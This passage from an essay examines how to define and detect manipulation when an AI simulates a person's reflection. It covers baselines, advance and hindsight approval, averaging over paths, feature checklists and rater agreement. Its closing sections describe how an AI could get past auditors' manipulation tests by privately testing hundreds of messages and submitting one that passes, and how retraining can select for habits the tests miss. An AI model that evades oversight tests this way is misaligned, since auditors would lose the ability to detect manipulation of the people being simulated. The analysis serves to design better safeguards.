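Harms's baseline also includes whatever other people would do to Ana if the AI did nothing. Suppose a cult recruiter will convert her unless the AI keeps him away. The baseline then contains the cult's values, so protecting her counts as manipulation. Harms accepts this objection and adds that the AI might even manipulate people on behalf of whoever would otherwise have manipulated them.

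He suggests a shorter comparison, with what the person would value if the AI froze for one minute. The AI could then build Ana a fortress against recruiters if she asked for one, because pausing construction for a minute would hardly affect her values. But a short comparison can miss slow changes. If the AI raises her chance of accepting the view by 0.1 percentage points a month, compared with freezing for that month, each month scores about 0.001. After 50 years, her chance has risen from 20% to 80%. Comparing those two chances directly gives a similarity of 0.4 and a score of 1.5.

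It isn't clear what doing nothing would mean in a simulation. If the AI gives Ana no arguments, her total stays at 0, and all 24 orders fail because each moves her by at least 0.375. If doing nothing means not choosing the order, the arguments still have to arrive in some order. The AI could predict the order in which the real Ana would have met them, which is at least a fact about her life. But that order might depend on which newspaper she reads, or on a brother who opposes the view. If he gives her both of his arguments before she hears the others, the baseline is −1.125.

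Someone responding to Harms proposed allowing a typical amount of influence. An AI asked to teach philosophy would then try neither to change the pupil's mind nor to leave it untouched. Ana's 24 orders move her total by 1.125, 0.625 or 0.375, with eight orders for each amount. The typical amount is therefore 0.625, but four of those eight orders move her towards accepting the view and four towards rejecting it.

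### If she had reflected under ideal conditions

Byrnes considers a more generous baseline: what a person would eventually work out on her own with unlimited time and good conditions for thinking. By this standard, an AI counsels her if it pushes her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it pushes her away from it. This would let the AI teach. Byrnes thinks the idea is worth considering, but he worries that endless time might drive someone mad and that many people might never converge on true beliefs. He also wonders whether this is a definition of manipulation at all, or a different goal to give an AI.

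For extrapolation, the baseline is indeed the goal, which makes the test circular:

1. The AI needs to know whether opening with the favourable arguments manipulates Ana.
2. By this test, it does if it takes her away from what she would conclude in ideal reflection.
3. To find out what she would conclude, the AI has to simulate ideal reflection.
4. In that simulation, Ana has to meet the arguments in some order.
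5. The simulation is ideal only if that order doesn't manipulate her.

The AI has to answer its original question before it can construct the baseline. Tests for real mistakes are also circular, but less so, because they require the AI to supply only some of the standards rather than the finished answer.

The AI could break the circle by assuming that one simulation is ideal. If it chooses the Ana who ended at +1.125, opening with the favourable arguments brings other copies of Ana closer to her and counts as counsel, while opening with the opposing ones counts as manipulation. If it chooses the Ana who ended at −1.125, both verdicts reverse. Both choices are self-consistent, so consistency gives the AI no reason to prefer either.

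Byrnes's person works things out *on her own*, so perhaps the AI should leave Ana alone and let the arguments occur to her. They would still occur to her in some order, which might depend on what she read that morning. Unlimited time could correct for this. Suppose she goes over the four arguments repeatedly, starting with the next one in line each time. Each argument then gets an average weight of 0.46875, and her average total is 0. But if she always starts with whichever argument impressed her most last time, the order and her total never change. Time corrects the bias only if she reviews her reasons in the right way, so the AI would have to decide how the ideal Ana reviews hers.

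### Approval before, during and after

If the AI asks Ana what she approves of, it doesn't have to construct a baseline. But her answer may depend on when it asks. She can approve of an influence in advance, from a description, or while it is happening, if the AI keeps asking and lets her stop, or in hindsight, after it has changed her.

| Influence | In advance | During | In hindsight |
|---|---|---|---|
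| a year of algebra | yes | often no | yes |
| a novel that turns altruists into egoists | no | less and less sure | yes |
| brainwashing her to love paperclips | no | no, until it takes hold | yes |

In Carlsmith's example, an altruist learns that reading a novel would convert her, though it contains no falsehoods or errors of logic. She would call it brainwashing before reading it and a better vision of life afterwards.

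The person approves in hindsight in every row, so hindsight approval can't separate algebra from brainwashing. Byrnes says the judgment should be made in advance for this reason, since a brainwashed person is by definition glad of what happened to her. The edit to Fred passes the disclosure test for the same reason. Disapproval in hindsight is more informative. If Ana regrets an influence even after it has had its full effect on her, that is some evidence against it. But her regret is weak evidence if something else has corrupted her. An Ana who loves paperclips, for example, may regret the years she spent on algebra.

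Asking Ana for approval during the influence protects her from sudden changes but not from gradual ones. If she approves any step that moves her view by no more than 5 points on a 100-point scale, twenty steps can take her from one end to the other, and the AI chooses which steps to offer. Asking during the influence also lets people quit at the wrong moment, as Fred the hunter-gatherer might well do by giving up algebra in the second week.

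### How far advance approval reaches

Yudkowsky's definition of CEV includes the clause "extrapolated as we wish that extrapolated", which gives people a say in the procedure as well as the result. If "we" means people as they are now, the clause requires their approval in advance. If it means people as they would be after extrapolation, the AI has to extrapolate them before it can learn how they want to be extrapolated.

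People can approve or reject methods they understand. Ana could forbid direct edits unless she asks for them, require equal time for both sides, and ask for a warning whenever her reasoning goes in circles. The auditors could then check the records against her list without needing a theory of good reasoning, at least where the list is specific.

She has more trouble with the order of the arguments. If she asks for a random order, chance decides her conclusion. She might think it fairer to hear first from the side she disagrees with, but then she will conclude in that side's favour. If she lets the AI choose the order, the AI decides her conclusion. If she asks for all 24 orders, she will learn that her conclusions are evenly split, but she probably wouldn't think to ask unless she already knew that she tends to favour early arguments.

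She also can't approve a lesson by its content beforehand, because telling her the content would already teach her the lesson. The AI can only describe the lesson, and she may approve it under one description and refuse it under another. How much this matters depends on what Yudkowsky calls distance, which is how hard it would be to explain the result to her as she is now. At short distance, she can consider the conclusion itself and say whether she accepts it. At medium distance, she would need years of education to judge the conclusion, so she can approve only the course of learning that leads to it.

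Carlsmith gives an example of an extrapolated self who is far from the present person. He imagines "galaxy Joe", a version of himself with full information and a brain the size of a galaxy. Galaxy Joe wants a world of tiny mirror-like machines that bounce light in complicated patterns. He can't explain the appeal, and his best short answer to whether the machines are conscious is no. The present Joe could instead create a world of happy puppies, but galaxy Joe warns him that this would be a ridiculous mistake. The present Joe can't tell whether galaxy Joe has discovered something precious or lost his way. Advance approval is therefore least useful in cases like this, where people have the most to learn from extrapolation.

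### Whether present attitudes have the authority

Carlsmith also gives reasons to doubt advance approval even when the person understands everything put to her. There are many ways to idealize a person, and the resulting selves may want different things. Anyone who lets an idealized self determine what a person should value therefore has to say which one has authority. Carlsmith assumes there are no independent facts about value to settle this, so the person's present attitudes are an obvious place to look for an answer.

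But a person may be as divided about procedures as about anything else. Ana may want to be led by argument on some days and by sympathy on others. Asking her to settle this with the best procedure is, in Carlsmith's comparison, like telling a group that disagrees about voting systems to vote on the question using the best system. The procedure she designs might also depend on the weather or what she had for breakfast, and so might her answer about which design was really hers.

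Carlsmith asks why her views about procedure, even if they are settled, should overrule her other attitudes. Someone may want a colleague to suffer and also want not to have that desire, and it isn't obvious why the second desire should take priority merely because it is about the first. The edit to Fred depends on an answer, because the AI favors his hope of hating nobody over his hatred of Steve.

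Finally, if a person's present views about procedure settle which procedure is right, those views can never be mistaken. But Ana may endorse a way of balancing principles against intuitions, then learn that it would lead her to stop loving her daughter more than strangers. She could reasonably conclude that the procedure is flawed. Other people might choose a procedure that kept them ignorant forever, and most of us would want to say they had chosen badly.

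One could try to correct such choices by asking what procedure the person would choose if she were already idealized. But this requires deciding how to idealize her for that choice, which raises the same question again. Requiring the idealized person to approve of the procedure that produced her isn't enough, because a skilled brainwasher can leave his victim convinced that she now sees the truth. Carlsmith also finds no natural place to stop checking. He imagines ten copies of himself thinking about every step for a thousand years, and wonders why it shouldn't be a hundred copies, or a billion years.

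He concludes that no hypothetical self has authority over you unless you choose to give it some, so in the end you have to decide what to value. He distinguishes this conclusion, which is about what makes things valuable, from the more modest question of which process you would be happy to defer to. A safety rule requires an answer only to the modest question. The auditors can still reject an edit because Ana ruled out edits, even if her ruling has no deep authority. But if she would accept two procedures that lead to opposite views of the distant future, the AI can't tell from her approval which view is hers.

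### Averaging over many paths

Carlsmith allows that idealized selves who disagree about many things may still agree on some. For example, none of his plausible idealized selves wants to devote everything to eating bricks. This suggests that the AI should consider many paths of reflection together. A reply to Byrnes's essay proposes a similar solution to path dependence, in which the AI combines the paths that should count, from a viewpoint before they diverge.

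Ana's average over all 24 orders is 0, so the AI gains nothing by preferring one of them. It can still gain by adding more paths for some orders than for others. Suppose a neighbour presents the arguments, and the AI includes three possible neighbours for each order that starts with an argument for the view but only one for each order that starts with an argument against it. Ana then accepts the view on 36 paths and rejects it on 12, so her average rises to about +0.35, even though the AI still includes all 24 orders.

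Someone therefore has to decide which paths count and how much. According to the same reply, the person's values determine which possibilities count, but the averaging was supposed to find those values. The reply adds that the combined values could help to shape the paths, so the AI might begin with a rough list, ask the combined Ana to improve it, and repeat. The result might still depend on the first list, because an Ana who begins at +0.35 may see nothing wrong with the extra neighbours.

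### The Alignment Research Center's proposal

The Alignment Research Center, an AI safety organization, gives a more definite answer about who decides. In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, Christiano, Cotra and Xu (2021) mainly discuss how to train an AI to report honestly what it knows, for example that a diamond is missing from its vault even though the camera still shows it. In an appendix, they suppose that an AI will answer such plain questions about possible futures, and ask how to build a goal from those answers.

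*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* proposes a chain of delegation. The AI predicts many versions of Ana as she might be tomorrow, and today's Ana asks about them. If one has missed a meal and another has eaten, she will probably prefer the one who ate. The Ana she picks then chooses a successor in the same way. After many steps, the last delegate judges what the AI should do now. Small errors could add up along the chain, but the paper treats this as a risk people already run, since their choices each day affect who they will be the next.

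The plain questions don't reveal clever manipulation. Ana can find out whether tomorrow's Ana has eaten and is unhurt, but not whether someone has talked her into a view she wouldn't really endorse. The proposal relies on the fact that such manipulation is rare by default, because it happens only when someone selects their actions very carefully. It doesn't require the AI to detect it.

Christiano and colleagues give the example of a brilliant marketer who wants as many paperclips as possible and designs a ten-second advertisement. Five years after seeing it, the viewer decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes himself to making them. Nothing in those five years looks wrong to him. But beforehand he didn't care which advertisement he saw, and nearly all the versions of him who saw a different one think the paperclips are a bad outcome. The AI should therefore average his judgments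 across the possible worlds that looked equally good to him in advance. If one advertisement in a thousand has this effect, the converted viewer's judgment makes up only a thousandth of the average, and nobody has to understand how the advertisement works.

This combines averaging with a kind of advance approval, because the person's indifference determines which paths are grouped together. It works well for Ana's case. Before she hears any arguments, she has no preference among the 24 orders, so the AI averages over all of them and gets 0. The three neighbours are still a problem. If she also doesn't care who presents the arguments, all 48 paths look equally good to her, and the average is +0.35. Her indifference determines which paths to include, but not whether the AI should give equal weight to each path or to each order.

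*Eliciting Latent Knowledge* also offers a partial remedy for the problem with hindsight. It separates the people who evaluate a possible future from the people who live in it, so that an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. In Ana's case, a copy who heard the opposing arguments first could judge the reflection of a copy who heard the favourable arguments first. The judge would at least have no reason to be grateful for the influence she was assessing, because she never underwent it. The report notes that an outside judge may have different preferences from the people whose future she judges, and here the two copies would disagree about the question they were reflecting on.

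To guard against a marketer, the AI has to consider what would have happened if the marketer had acted differently. According to the report, it is unclear whether an AI could answer such questions, and this may remain an open problem even if the AI answers plain questions honestly. An extrapolating AI has an advantage because it can run the alternative paths. But it also writes them, so a manipulative AI could make manipulation common among them. If 900 of the thousand advertisements promote paperclips, the average favours paperclips. The auditors would have to generate the list of paths themselves, or choose a random method for doing so before the run.

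Averaging can also go wrong when nobody is manipulating anyone. Christiano and colleagues imagine that people reason well only in a certain atmosphere, and that in most others they slowly go mad without anyone noticing. Averaging over many atmospheres would then make madness look like the proper result of reflection. The average can't distinguish an unusual conclusion caused by an adversary's trick from one that depends on a condition good reasoning needs.

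They therefore treat the average only as a presumption. An argument can overcome it, such as the argument that one situation is closest to the conditions humans are adapted to. They refuse to favour a situation merely because it is the default, since the default may include sophisticated adversaries, as it did with the recruiter. They think fairly simple reasoning and a slow, cautious path may be enough, because an atmosphere is not an adversary.

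This exception is harder to apply to moral education. Suppose Ana can answer the argument that most future people would never exist if people today chose differently, but only after a course in logic. She accepts the view on the 10 of 100 paths that include the course and rejects it on the other 90. The course may be a condition her reasoning needs, like air, or an influence like the marketer's advertisement. Judging it by whether it resembles the conditions in which humans evolved counts against it, since those conditions included no courses in logic.

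Ana could settle this beforehand by preferring the paths that include the course. The other 90 would then no longer look equally good to her, so they would drop out of the average. But she would have to rely on a description of the course. She might well want "ten weeks of practice in spotting bad arguments" and refuse "ten weeks of puzzles, after which most people change their moral views", though both descriptions could be true of the same course.

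## Lists of features, human ratings and combined tests

Every account so far misses some influence that looks manipulative. A year of nagging still works when it is disclosed, the order of Ana's arguments puts no pressure on her, and once the AI has lowered Fred's hatred, he is glad it did. Some philosophers conclude that no single definition will cover all these cases. They either look for a cluster of features or examine each influence without asking whether to call it manipulation.

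### Clusters instead of definitions

Felicia Ackerman argued in 1995 that the word "manipulation" has "combinatorial vagueness". According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, she connects it with features such as inhibiting rational deliberation, deceptiveness, unethicalness, shrewdness, pressure, and playing on non-rational impulses. She holds that no single feature is necessary or sufficient for manipulation, and that it is vague which combinations are enough.

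In *An Elusive Concept*, Cohen (2025) uses an ordinary morning to show how varied manipulation is. You set your alarm clock ten minutes fast to hurry yourself out of bed. Your daughter won't change out of her pajamas, so you tell her that dressing faster than you will prove she is a grown-up. On the stairs you manage a big smile for your grouchy landlord. Cohen counts all three acts as manipulation and asks what single concept could unify them.

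His answer, in *Manipulation: The Anatomy*, is a list of ten criteria. None is necessary, and the more of them an influence meets, the closer it comes to a typical case. Cohen doesn't propose adding them up, but that is the obvious way for an AI to use them. Suppose an auditor gives one point for each criterion that an influence meets:

| Criterion | AI orders the arguments to win Ana's agreement | Friend nags Ana for a year | AI lowers Fred's hatred |
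|---|---|---|---|
| kind of intention | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| intensity of intention | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| getting into the target's head | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| exploiting a psychological vulnerability | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| bypassing or subverting rational control | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| lack of transparency | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| effect on the target | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| done for the influencer's sake | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| target as a pawn in a grand plan | 0 | 0 | 0 |
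| target would not expect the influence | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Total** | **6** | **4** | **4** |

If 5 points are enough for rejection, the auditor rejects the order and permits the nagging and the edit. But a second auditor may think a year of nagging subverts Ana's rational control by wearing her down. Changing that one score raises the nagging to 5 points, enough for rejection. There are also 252 ways to score exactly 5 on ten criteria, and they needn't be equally bad. Cohen thinks perception determines which combinations count as manipulation, so a fixed threshold would be a crude substitute for it.

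The AI could also lower its score by telling Ana that it will choose the order and that the order may sway her. The influence is then transparent and Ana expects it, so the score falls from 6 to 4. But she may still keep her old weights and her conclusion, as she could in the disclosure test.

In *How to Think about the Basic Moral Status of Manipulation*, Cohen also denies that manipulation is typically bad. He argues that no wrong-making feature, such as deception, exploitation or disrespect for autonomy, occurs in every case. He calls manipulation a "social lubricant" that helps people cooperate and understand one another where arguments would not. For example, he would count it as manipulation to calm someone's insecurities by non-rational means so that a conversation can start. According to the encyclopedia, however, a morally neutral definition only changes the question, since one still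 has to explain why the wrongful cases are wrong.

If Cohen is right, an AI that removed all manipulation from the simulation would leave Ana among people who never put her at ease or coaxed her out of a bad mood, and she would hardly have "grown up farther together" with them. The AI would have to let her friends charm her when she is nervous but stop them from using the same charm to change her view of the distant future, and knowing that both are manipulation would not help it decide which to allow.

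### Asking about the feature instead

Other philosophers think the definition matters less than people suppose. Barnhill, in *How philosophy might contribute to the practical ethics of online manipulation*, advises against dwelling on whether a particular influence fits one account or another. When people call an influence manipulative, she would identify the feature that prompted the charge and ask whether influence of that form is problematic. Sunstein makes a similar compromise when he defines manipulation only approximately for the purposes of a legal right.

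This suits Ana's case quite well. The AI chooses the order of arguments that determines her conclusion, which is a problem for extrapolation whether or not it is called manipulation. People may still disagree about whether an early argument deserves extra weight, but they could debate this without settling what "manipulation" means.

Sophie Gibert likewise argued in 2023 that philosophers can answer important moral questions about manipulation without defining it. One might then explain what is wrong in each case by appealing to some other right, such as a right not to be lied to. In a simulation, this approach would direct attention to the real Ana. Like the real Fred, she could object if the AI acted in her name on a conclusion it had planted.

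But Barnhill's method starts when somebody alleges manipulation. Her main example is political influence online, where users, journalists and rival campaigns have reasons to complain. Ana cannot complain about an order she doesn't know the AI chose, so the auditors have to look for suspicious features themselves, and they will mostly look for ones they have seen before.

### Free will and prediction

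Byrnes is more pessimistic. In *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, he argues that people's idea of manipulation depends on a mistaken picture of free will, in which a person's will is a source of action with no causes behind it. If Bob lies to Ahmed about what a button does and Ahmed presses it, the action seems to come from Bob's will, with Ahmed as his instrument. Learning the causes of any behavior can make it look manipulated in the same way. Someone who knows that the hormone ghrelin makes her hungry may feel that it is controlling her like a puppet.

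The argument can be set out in four steps:

1. People recognize manipulation by asking whether an action traces back to the person's own will or to somebody else's.
2. This makes sense only if the will has no earlier causes.
3. The better an observer can predict someone from their biology and surroundings, the less the observer sees a will of that kind.
4. So an AI that predicts people very well will have little use for the idea of manipulation when it makes plans.

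Byrnes compares this to the way the moon seems to follow you when you walk at night. You could have that impression every evening and still plan lunar trajectories at NASA, because you would use different models at work. Similarly, an AI might keep an intuitive idea of manipulation but plan with a far better model of people that doesn't use that idea.

Several commenters on the post dispute the first step. One gives an example of manipulation that doesn't mention free will. A and H have different preferences, and A tells H falsehoods or partial truths that predictably give H false beliefs. H then acts on those beliefs in a way that serves A. Byrnes answers that the picture of free will affects how people think about such cases in general, even if a single example doesn't mention it. He adds that he wanted to make it an open question whether manipulation has a precise definition.

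The commenter's description covers a liar who sends Fred to the wrong box. It fits Ana less well, because she can weigh the four arguments badly without believing anything false about them.

Another commenter questions the second step by borrowing from control theory, the engineering of systems such as thermostats. A thermostat controls the temperature because it acts to reduce the difference between the current temperature and the one set on the dial. This is true even if we know exactly what causes the thermostat to act. The aims test relies on an equally modest notion of aiming at a conclusion.

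The most useful proposal in the discussion replaces "manipulation" with *legitimacy*. It relies on the philosopher Bas van Fraassen's reflection principle, which says how a person should regard her own future opinions:

P_now(A | P_later(A) = *x*) = *x*

Under this principle, if you learned that you will later be 80% confident of A, you should be 80% confident of it now. There are exceptions, since you shouldn't defer to the opinions you will have when you are drunk or after someone has gaslit you. The commenter calls a process of changing your mind legitimate if it respects the principle and illegitimate otherwise.

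Suppose Ana is 50% confident that future people count equally. If she learns that a fair discussion will leave her 80% confident, she has some reason to move towards 80% now. But if she learns that the AI will bring her to 80% whether or not the view is right, her future confidence is no evidence for the view, and she should stay at 50%, however well the AI can predict her. The commenter admits that what makes a process legitimate is an open question, and expects the answer to be as complicated as human values. Ana can refuse to defer to an AI that would persuade her either way, but usually she won't know whether hers would.

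Another, simpler objection is that many cases are clear, such as therapy and coaching, which people consent to. Someone else replies that quite a few clients later feel their therapist or coach manipulated them, so there may be fewer clear cases than it seems.

Even if Byrnes is right about what an AI would come to think, auditors can still use the idea of manipulation, because the AI doesn't need to believe in it for them to swap its predictions or rerun Ana's reflection in another order. His argument counts more strongly against the hope that an AI will restrain itself because it dislikes manipulating people.

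### Measuring manipulation by real systems

Researchers who study recommender systems and chatbots have had to measure manipulation without agreeing on what it is. In *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems*, Carroll, Chan and colleagues (2023) describe four properties that a definition might use: incentives, intent, covertness and harm. They are concerned with manipulation that nobody designed. For example, a system trained to keep people watching might steer them into a long video series that they finish only because they have already spent so many hours on it.

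An AI has an *incentive* to influence something if doing so would increase its reward in training. Researchers can represent this in a causal influence diagram, which has nodes for the AI's decisions, features of its environment, and its reward. The AI has an incentive to control a feature if a path runs from its decision through that feature to its reward. If an AI is rewarded whenever simulated people agree, a path runs from the AI's choice of how to order the arguments, through Ana's conclusion, to the reward. There is no such path if the reward depends only on whether the AI keeps accurate records.

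Developers can also hide an incentive by having the system choose its actions with a deliberately wrong model, in which those actions don't affect certain parts of a person's mind. In a simulation, one component could choose the order of the arguments as though order never mattered, while another simulated Ana's mind accurately. The first component would have no incentive to favour any order. It might still choose a lopsided order by accident, and Carroll and colleagues note that incentives are neither necessary nor sufficient for manipulation.

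*Intent* is harder to measure. One definition they report comes from Hal Ashton, who based it on criminal law. A system intends a result if it had alternatives, can observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefits from it. An AI that runs Ana's reflection almost always meets the first three conditions, because it has 24 orders to choose from, can read her conclusion, and can predict what each order will do. Whether it intends her conclusion then depends on whether it benefits from that conclusion, which the auditors may not know.

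To measure *covertness*, researchers could ask people whether they noticed a system influencing them, but people tend to say yes to such questions (acquiescence bias). In a simulation, auditors can control for this by putting the same question to copies of Ana whom the AI steered and to copies who heard the arguments in a random order. If 60% of the first group and 50% of the second say that someone influenced their view, the steered copies have noticed very little of the steering.

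*Harm* requires a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. Some researchers estimate how people would have changed without the system, or mark off a "delicate state", such as beliefs or moods, that the system must have no incentive to change. Carroll and colleagues observe that both methods involve hidden value judgments. They also reject the more cautious option of counting all intentional influence as manipulation, because a program that orders mathematics exercises to help students learn more would then count as manipulative. Treating Ana's values as a delicate state would defeat the purpose of extrapolating her, as Max Harms's formula did.

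Outsiders can seldom experiment on commercial recommender systems, and companies have little reason to help them demonstrate manipulation. By contrast, an auditor with full access to a simulation can repeat any experiment on the same person. But the developer controls that access and may have just as little reason to grant it.

Article 5 of the EU's AI Act combines several of these properties. It bans AI systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques with the aim or effect of materially distorting people's behaviour. The ban applies only if the system appreciably impairs people's ability to make an informed decision, leads them to a decision they would not otherwise have made, and causes significant harm or is reasonably likely to. Because the rule covers effects as well as aims, a company cannot escape it merely by saying it did not mean to manipulate anyone.

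These conditions make sense in a law that carries large fines, since each one exempts some harmless product. In an extrapolation, they would exempt far too much. The AI that orders Ana's arguments impairs her ability to decide, and she would have decided differently otherwise, but any significant harm is hard to identify. The simulated Ana may not be a person, and the real Ana loses nothing until the AI acts on the result.

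### Asking people

*Manipulation as Conceptual Metaphor* (Cohen 2025) suggests that people recognize manipulation by seeing an influence as operating a person like a machine. Argument and other influence usually come mixed together, and as some feature of the mixture changes, people at some point start to see manipulation. If so, the natural test is to show people the influence and ask whether they see manipulation. One of Byrnes's commenters makes a similar practical proposal. Drawing the line takes judgment, but humans can supply it, and the results may be good enough even if no exact definition exists.

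Auditors could show raters extracts from the log of Ana's reflection and have each rater label them "manipulative" or "not manipulative". They should be careful about how they report agreement. Suppose two raters each flag 10 extracts out of 100 and give the same label to 88. That sounds impressive, but they both flagged only 4 extracts, and another 12 divided them. If they had flagged extracts at random, they would have agreed on 0.1 × 0.1 + 0.9 × 0.9 = 82% anyway. A standard measure called kappa, which runs from 0 for chance agreement to 1 for perfect agreement, corrects for this:

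κ = (0.88 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82) ≈ 0.33

So the raters agree only a third as far beyond chance as they could. That is poor for an operational test.

Raters may also react to things that shouldn't matter. Michael Klenk, Sunny Xun Liu and Jeff Hancock reported in 2021 that people judge online influences to be more manipulative than similar offline ones, so raters might be harder on an AI than on a neighbour who says the same thing. They might also be easier on it when they like the conclusion Ana reaches. The auditors can check for this second bias by making a mirror image of each extract, with the two sides swapped and everything else unchanged. If a rater calls "for, for, against, against" fair and "against, against, for, for" manipulative, her labels reflect her opinion about future people.

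High agreement among raters would not be enough either. A rater who reads the log of a single run sees four reasonable arguments and a thoughtful woman making up her mind. All the raters could pass it, with a kappa of 1 across all the extracts, because none of them can see that reversing the order of the arguments would have changed her conclusion. They would need to compare the two runs. Even then, they might disagree about how to interpret the difference, as philosophers do.

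In a reflection with millions of steps, the AI would have to learn the raters' judgments and apply them itself. It could then gradually shift those judgments, as Byrnes fears it would shift people's norms. A fixed panel of real people outside the simulation would help, though it could not label every step.

### Several tests at once

If no single test catches every case of manipulation, the AI could run several. Some philosophers already combine conditions in their definitions. Joel Rudinow, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, defined manipulation in 1978 as influence by deception or by playing on a supposed weakness. On the encyclopedia's reading, Patricia Greenspan requires elements of both deception and pressure. In 1980, Robert Goodin proposed two questions, whether the interference is deceptive and whether it is contrary to the person's "putative will". An extrapolating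 AI would struggle with the second question because it is still trying to work out Ana's will.

A rule that rejects an influence when *any* test flags it will miss less manipulation but raise more false alarms than a rule that requires *all* the tests to flag it. The choice matters more in a longer reflection, because small error rates add up over many steps.

Take a single test that passes 99.9% of legitimate steps. If its errors on different steps are independent, the chance that an honest reflection of 1,000 steps gets through without a false alarm is

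0.999^1000 ≈ 0.37

So about 63% of honest reflections contain at least one false alarm. Now suppose the test misses only 1% of manipulative messages, and an AI tries 500 of them. The chance that at least one passes is

1 − 0.99^500 ≈ 0.993

A test that looks excellent on one message therefore fails almost every time against a persistent AI.

The next table uses weaker tests, each with a 0.1% false-alarm rate and a 10% miss rate, and assumes that different tests also err independently.

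| Reject when | Honest 1,000-step reflections without a false alarm | Manipulative messages missed | Chance that at least one of 500 passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| the only test objects | 37% | 10% | almost 100% |
| either of two tests objects | 14% | 1% | 99.3% |
| any of three tests objects | 5% | 0.1% | 39% |
| at least two of three object | 99.7% | 2.8% | almost 100% |

Requiring two objections before rejecting nearly eliminates false alarms, but an AI that keeps trying still gets past the tests. Rejecting on any objection is much better at stopping such an AI, but it raises false alarms in 95% of honest reflections.

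"Spoils" may be too strong, because after a false alarm the AI could leave out the step and carry on. For most steps this would do no harm, but Ana has only four arguments. If a test wrongly rejects one of the two favourable ones, she hears one argument for the view and two against it. With weights of 1, 0.5 and 0.25, she accepts the view only if the favourable argument comes first, which happens in a third of the orders instead of half. A test that is slightly more likely to reject vivid arguments could bias a whole reflection in this way, even if it catches all manipulation.

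Auditors can do better with the same single test if they count rejections and stop the run at the sixth. Over 1,000 steps, an honest AI should trigger about one false alarm, and the chance that it reaches six and is stopped is about 0.06%. If an AI sends manipulative messages and the test misses 1% of them, the chance that any message gets through before the sixth rejection is 1 − 0.99^6, or about 6%.

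The table is too optimistic, however, because it assumes that the tests fail independently, and different tests often miss the same kinds of manipulation. Suppose 5% of manipulative messages are of a kind that none of the tests can detect, such as a misleading selection of true facts from a library that no auditor has read. If each test misses 10% of manipulative messages, including that 5%, three tests together miss slightly over 5%, instead of 0.1%. Adding more tests of the same sort would not bring the figure below 5%.

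### When the AI chooses what to submit

All these figures also depend on the AI not testing its messages before it sends them. But an AI that can simulate Ana can probably run a copy of the auditors' tests too. It could try 500 manipulative messages in private, discard those that fail, and submit one that passes. The auditors would see a single message and no rejections, so they couldn't learn anything by counting rejections.

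Suppose the auditors think that 1 AI in 100 is trying to manipulate Ana. They apply a test that passes 99.9% of honest messages and 1% of manipulative ones, and the message passes. If manipulative AIs don't search beforehand, the chance that this one is manipulative falls to about 1 in 10,000:

(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.999) ≈ 0.0001

If they do search through 500 candidates, they have a message that passes 99.3% of the time. Replacing the 1% in the formula with 99.3% gives about 0.0099, so the auditors are back at 1 in 100 and have learned practically nothing from an accurate test.

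Adding tests makes the search longer. In the table, a third independent test with a 10% miss rate cut the chance of a successful search from 99.3% to 39%, but the chance returns to 99.3% if the AI tries 5,000 messages instead of 500. The AI needs ten times as much computing for each such test, which may be little for a system that can simulate fifty years of someone's life. Tests that share a blind spot protect even less, because the AI can learn which kinds of message get through and send only those.

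The AI may also choose, from the messages that pass, the one that influences Ana most. Manipulative remarks that a test misses by chance are often trivial, such as slight flattery, but this search makes it more likely that the missed remark is the one in thousands that changes her mind.

Byrnes's commenters argue about whether an AI would behave like this. One imagines an AI that follows instructions but also likes pink ponies. Its user tells it not to influence him in ways he would count as manipulation. The commenter expects the AI to look for plans that influence the user without triggering its manipulation detector, and thinks an outside observer like himself would call the result manipulation. Another commenter replies that an AI that truly wanted to avoid manipulating people would have no reason to get around its own detector, much as someone who wants to be honest does not look for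 lies that feel true. On this view, the AI would use all its intelligence to notice manipulation.

The reply seems right about an AI with that motive. But it makes the test depend on the motive, and the auditors wanted a test because they could not be sure of it. Habits that the tests miss can also be selected without any such motive. If the developers retrain the AI every time the auditors reject something, they will end up with an AI whose messages pass. Some of its habits will have survived because they are honest, and others because the tests miss them. Carroll and colleagues make a similar point about recommender systems, in which repeated retraining and tuning may favour long-term manipulation even if each version is optimised only for short-term results.

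The auditors can make private search harder by limiting the AI's computing power, logging every candidate message it considers, or writing the messages themselves. They can also keep one test secret. If that test misses 10% of manipulative messages, does not share the known tests' blind spots, and the AI has no way to search against it, it will catch 90% of the manipulative messages that passed the known tests. The secret test works best the first time, because once the auditors tell the developers what it caught and the developers correct the AI, the next version has begun to learn what the test detects.
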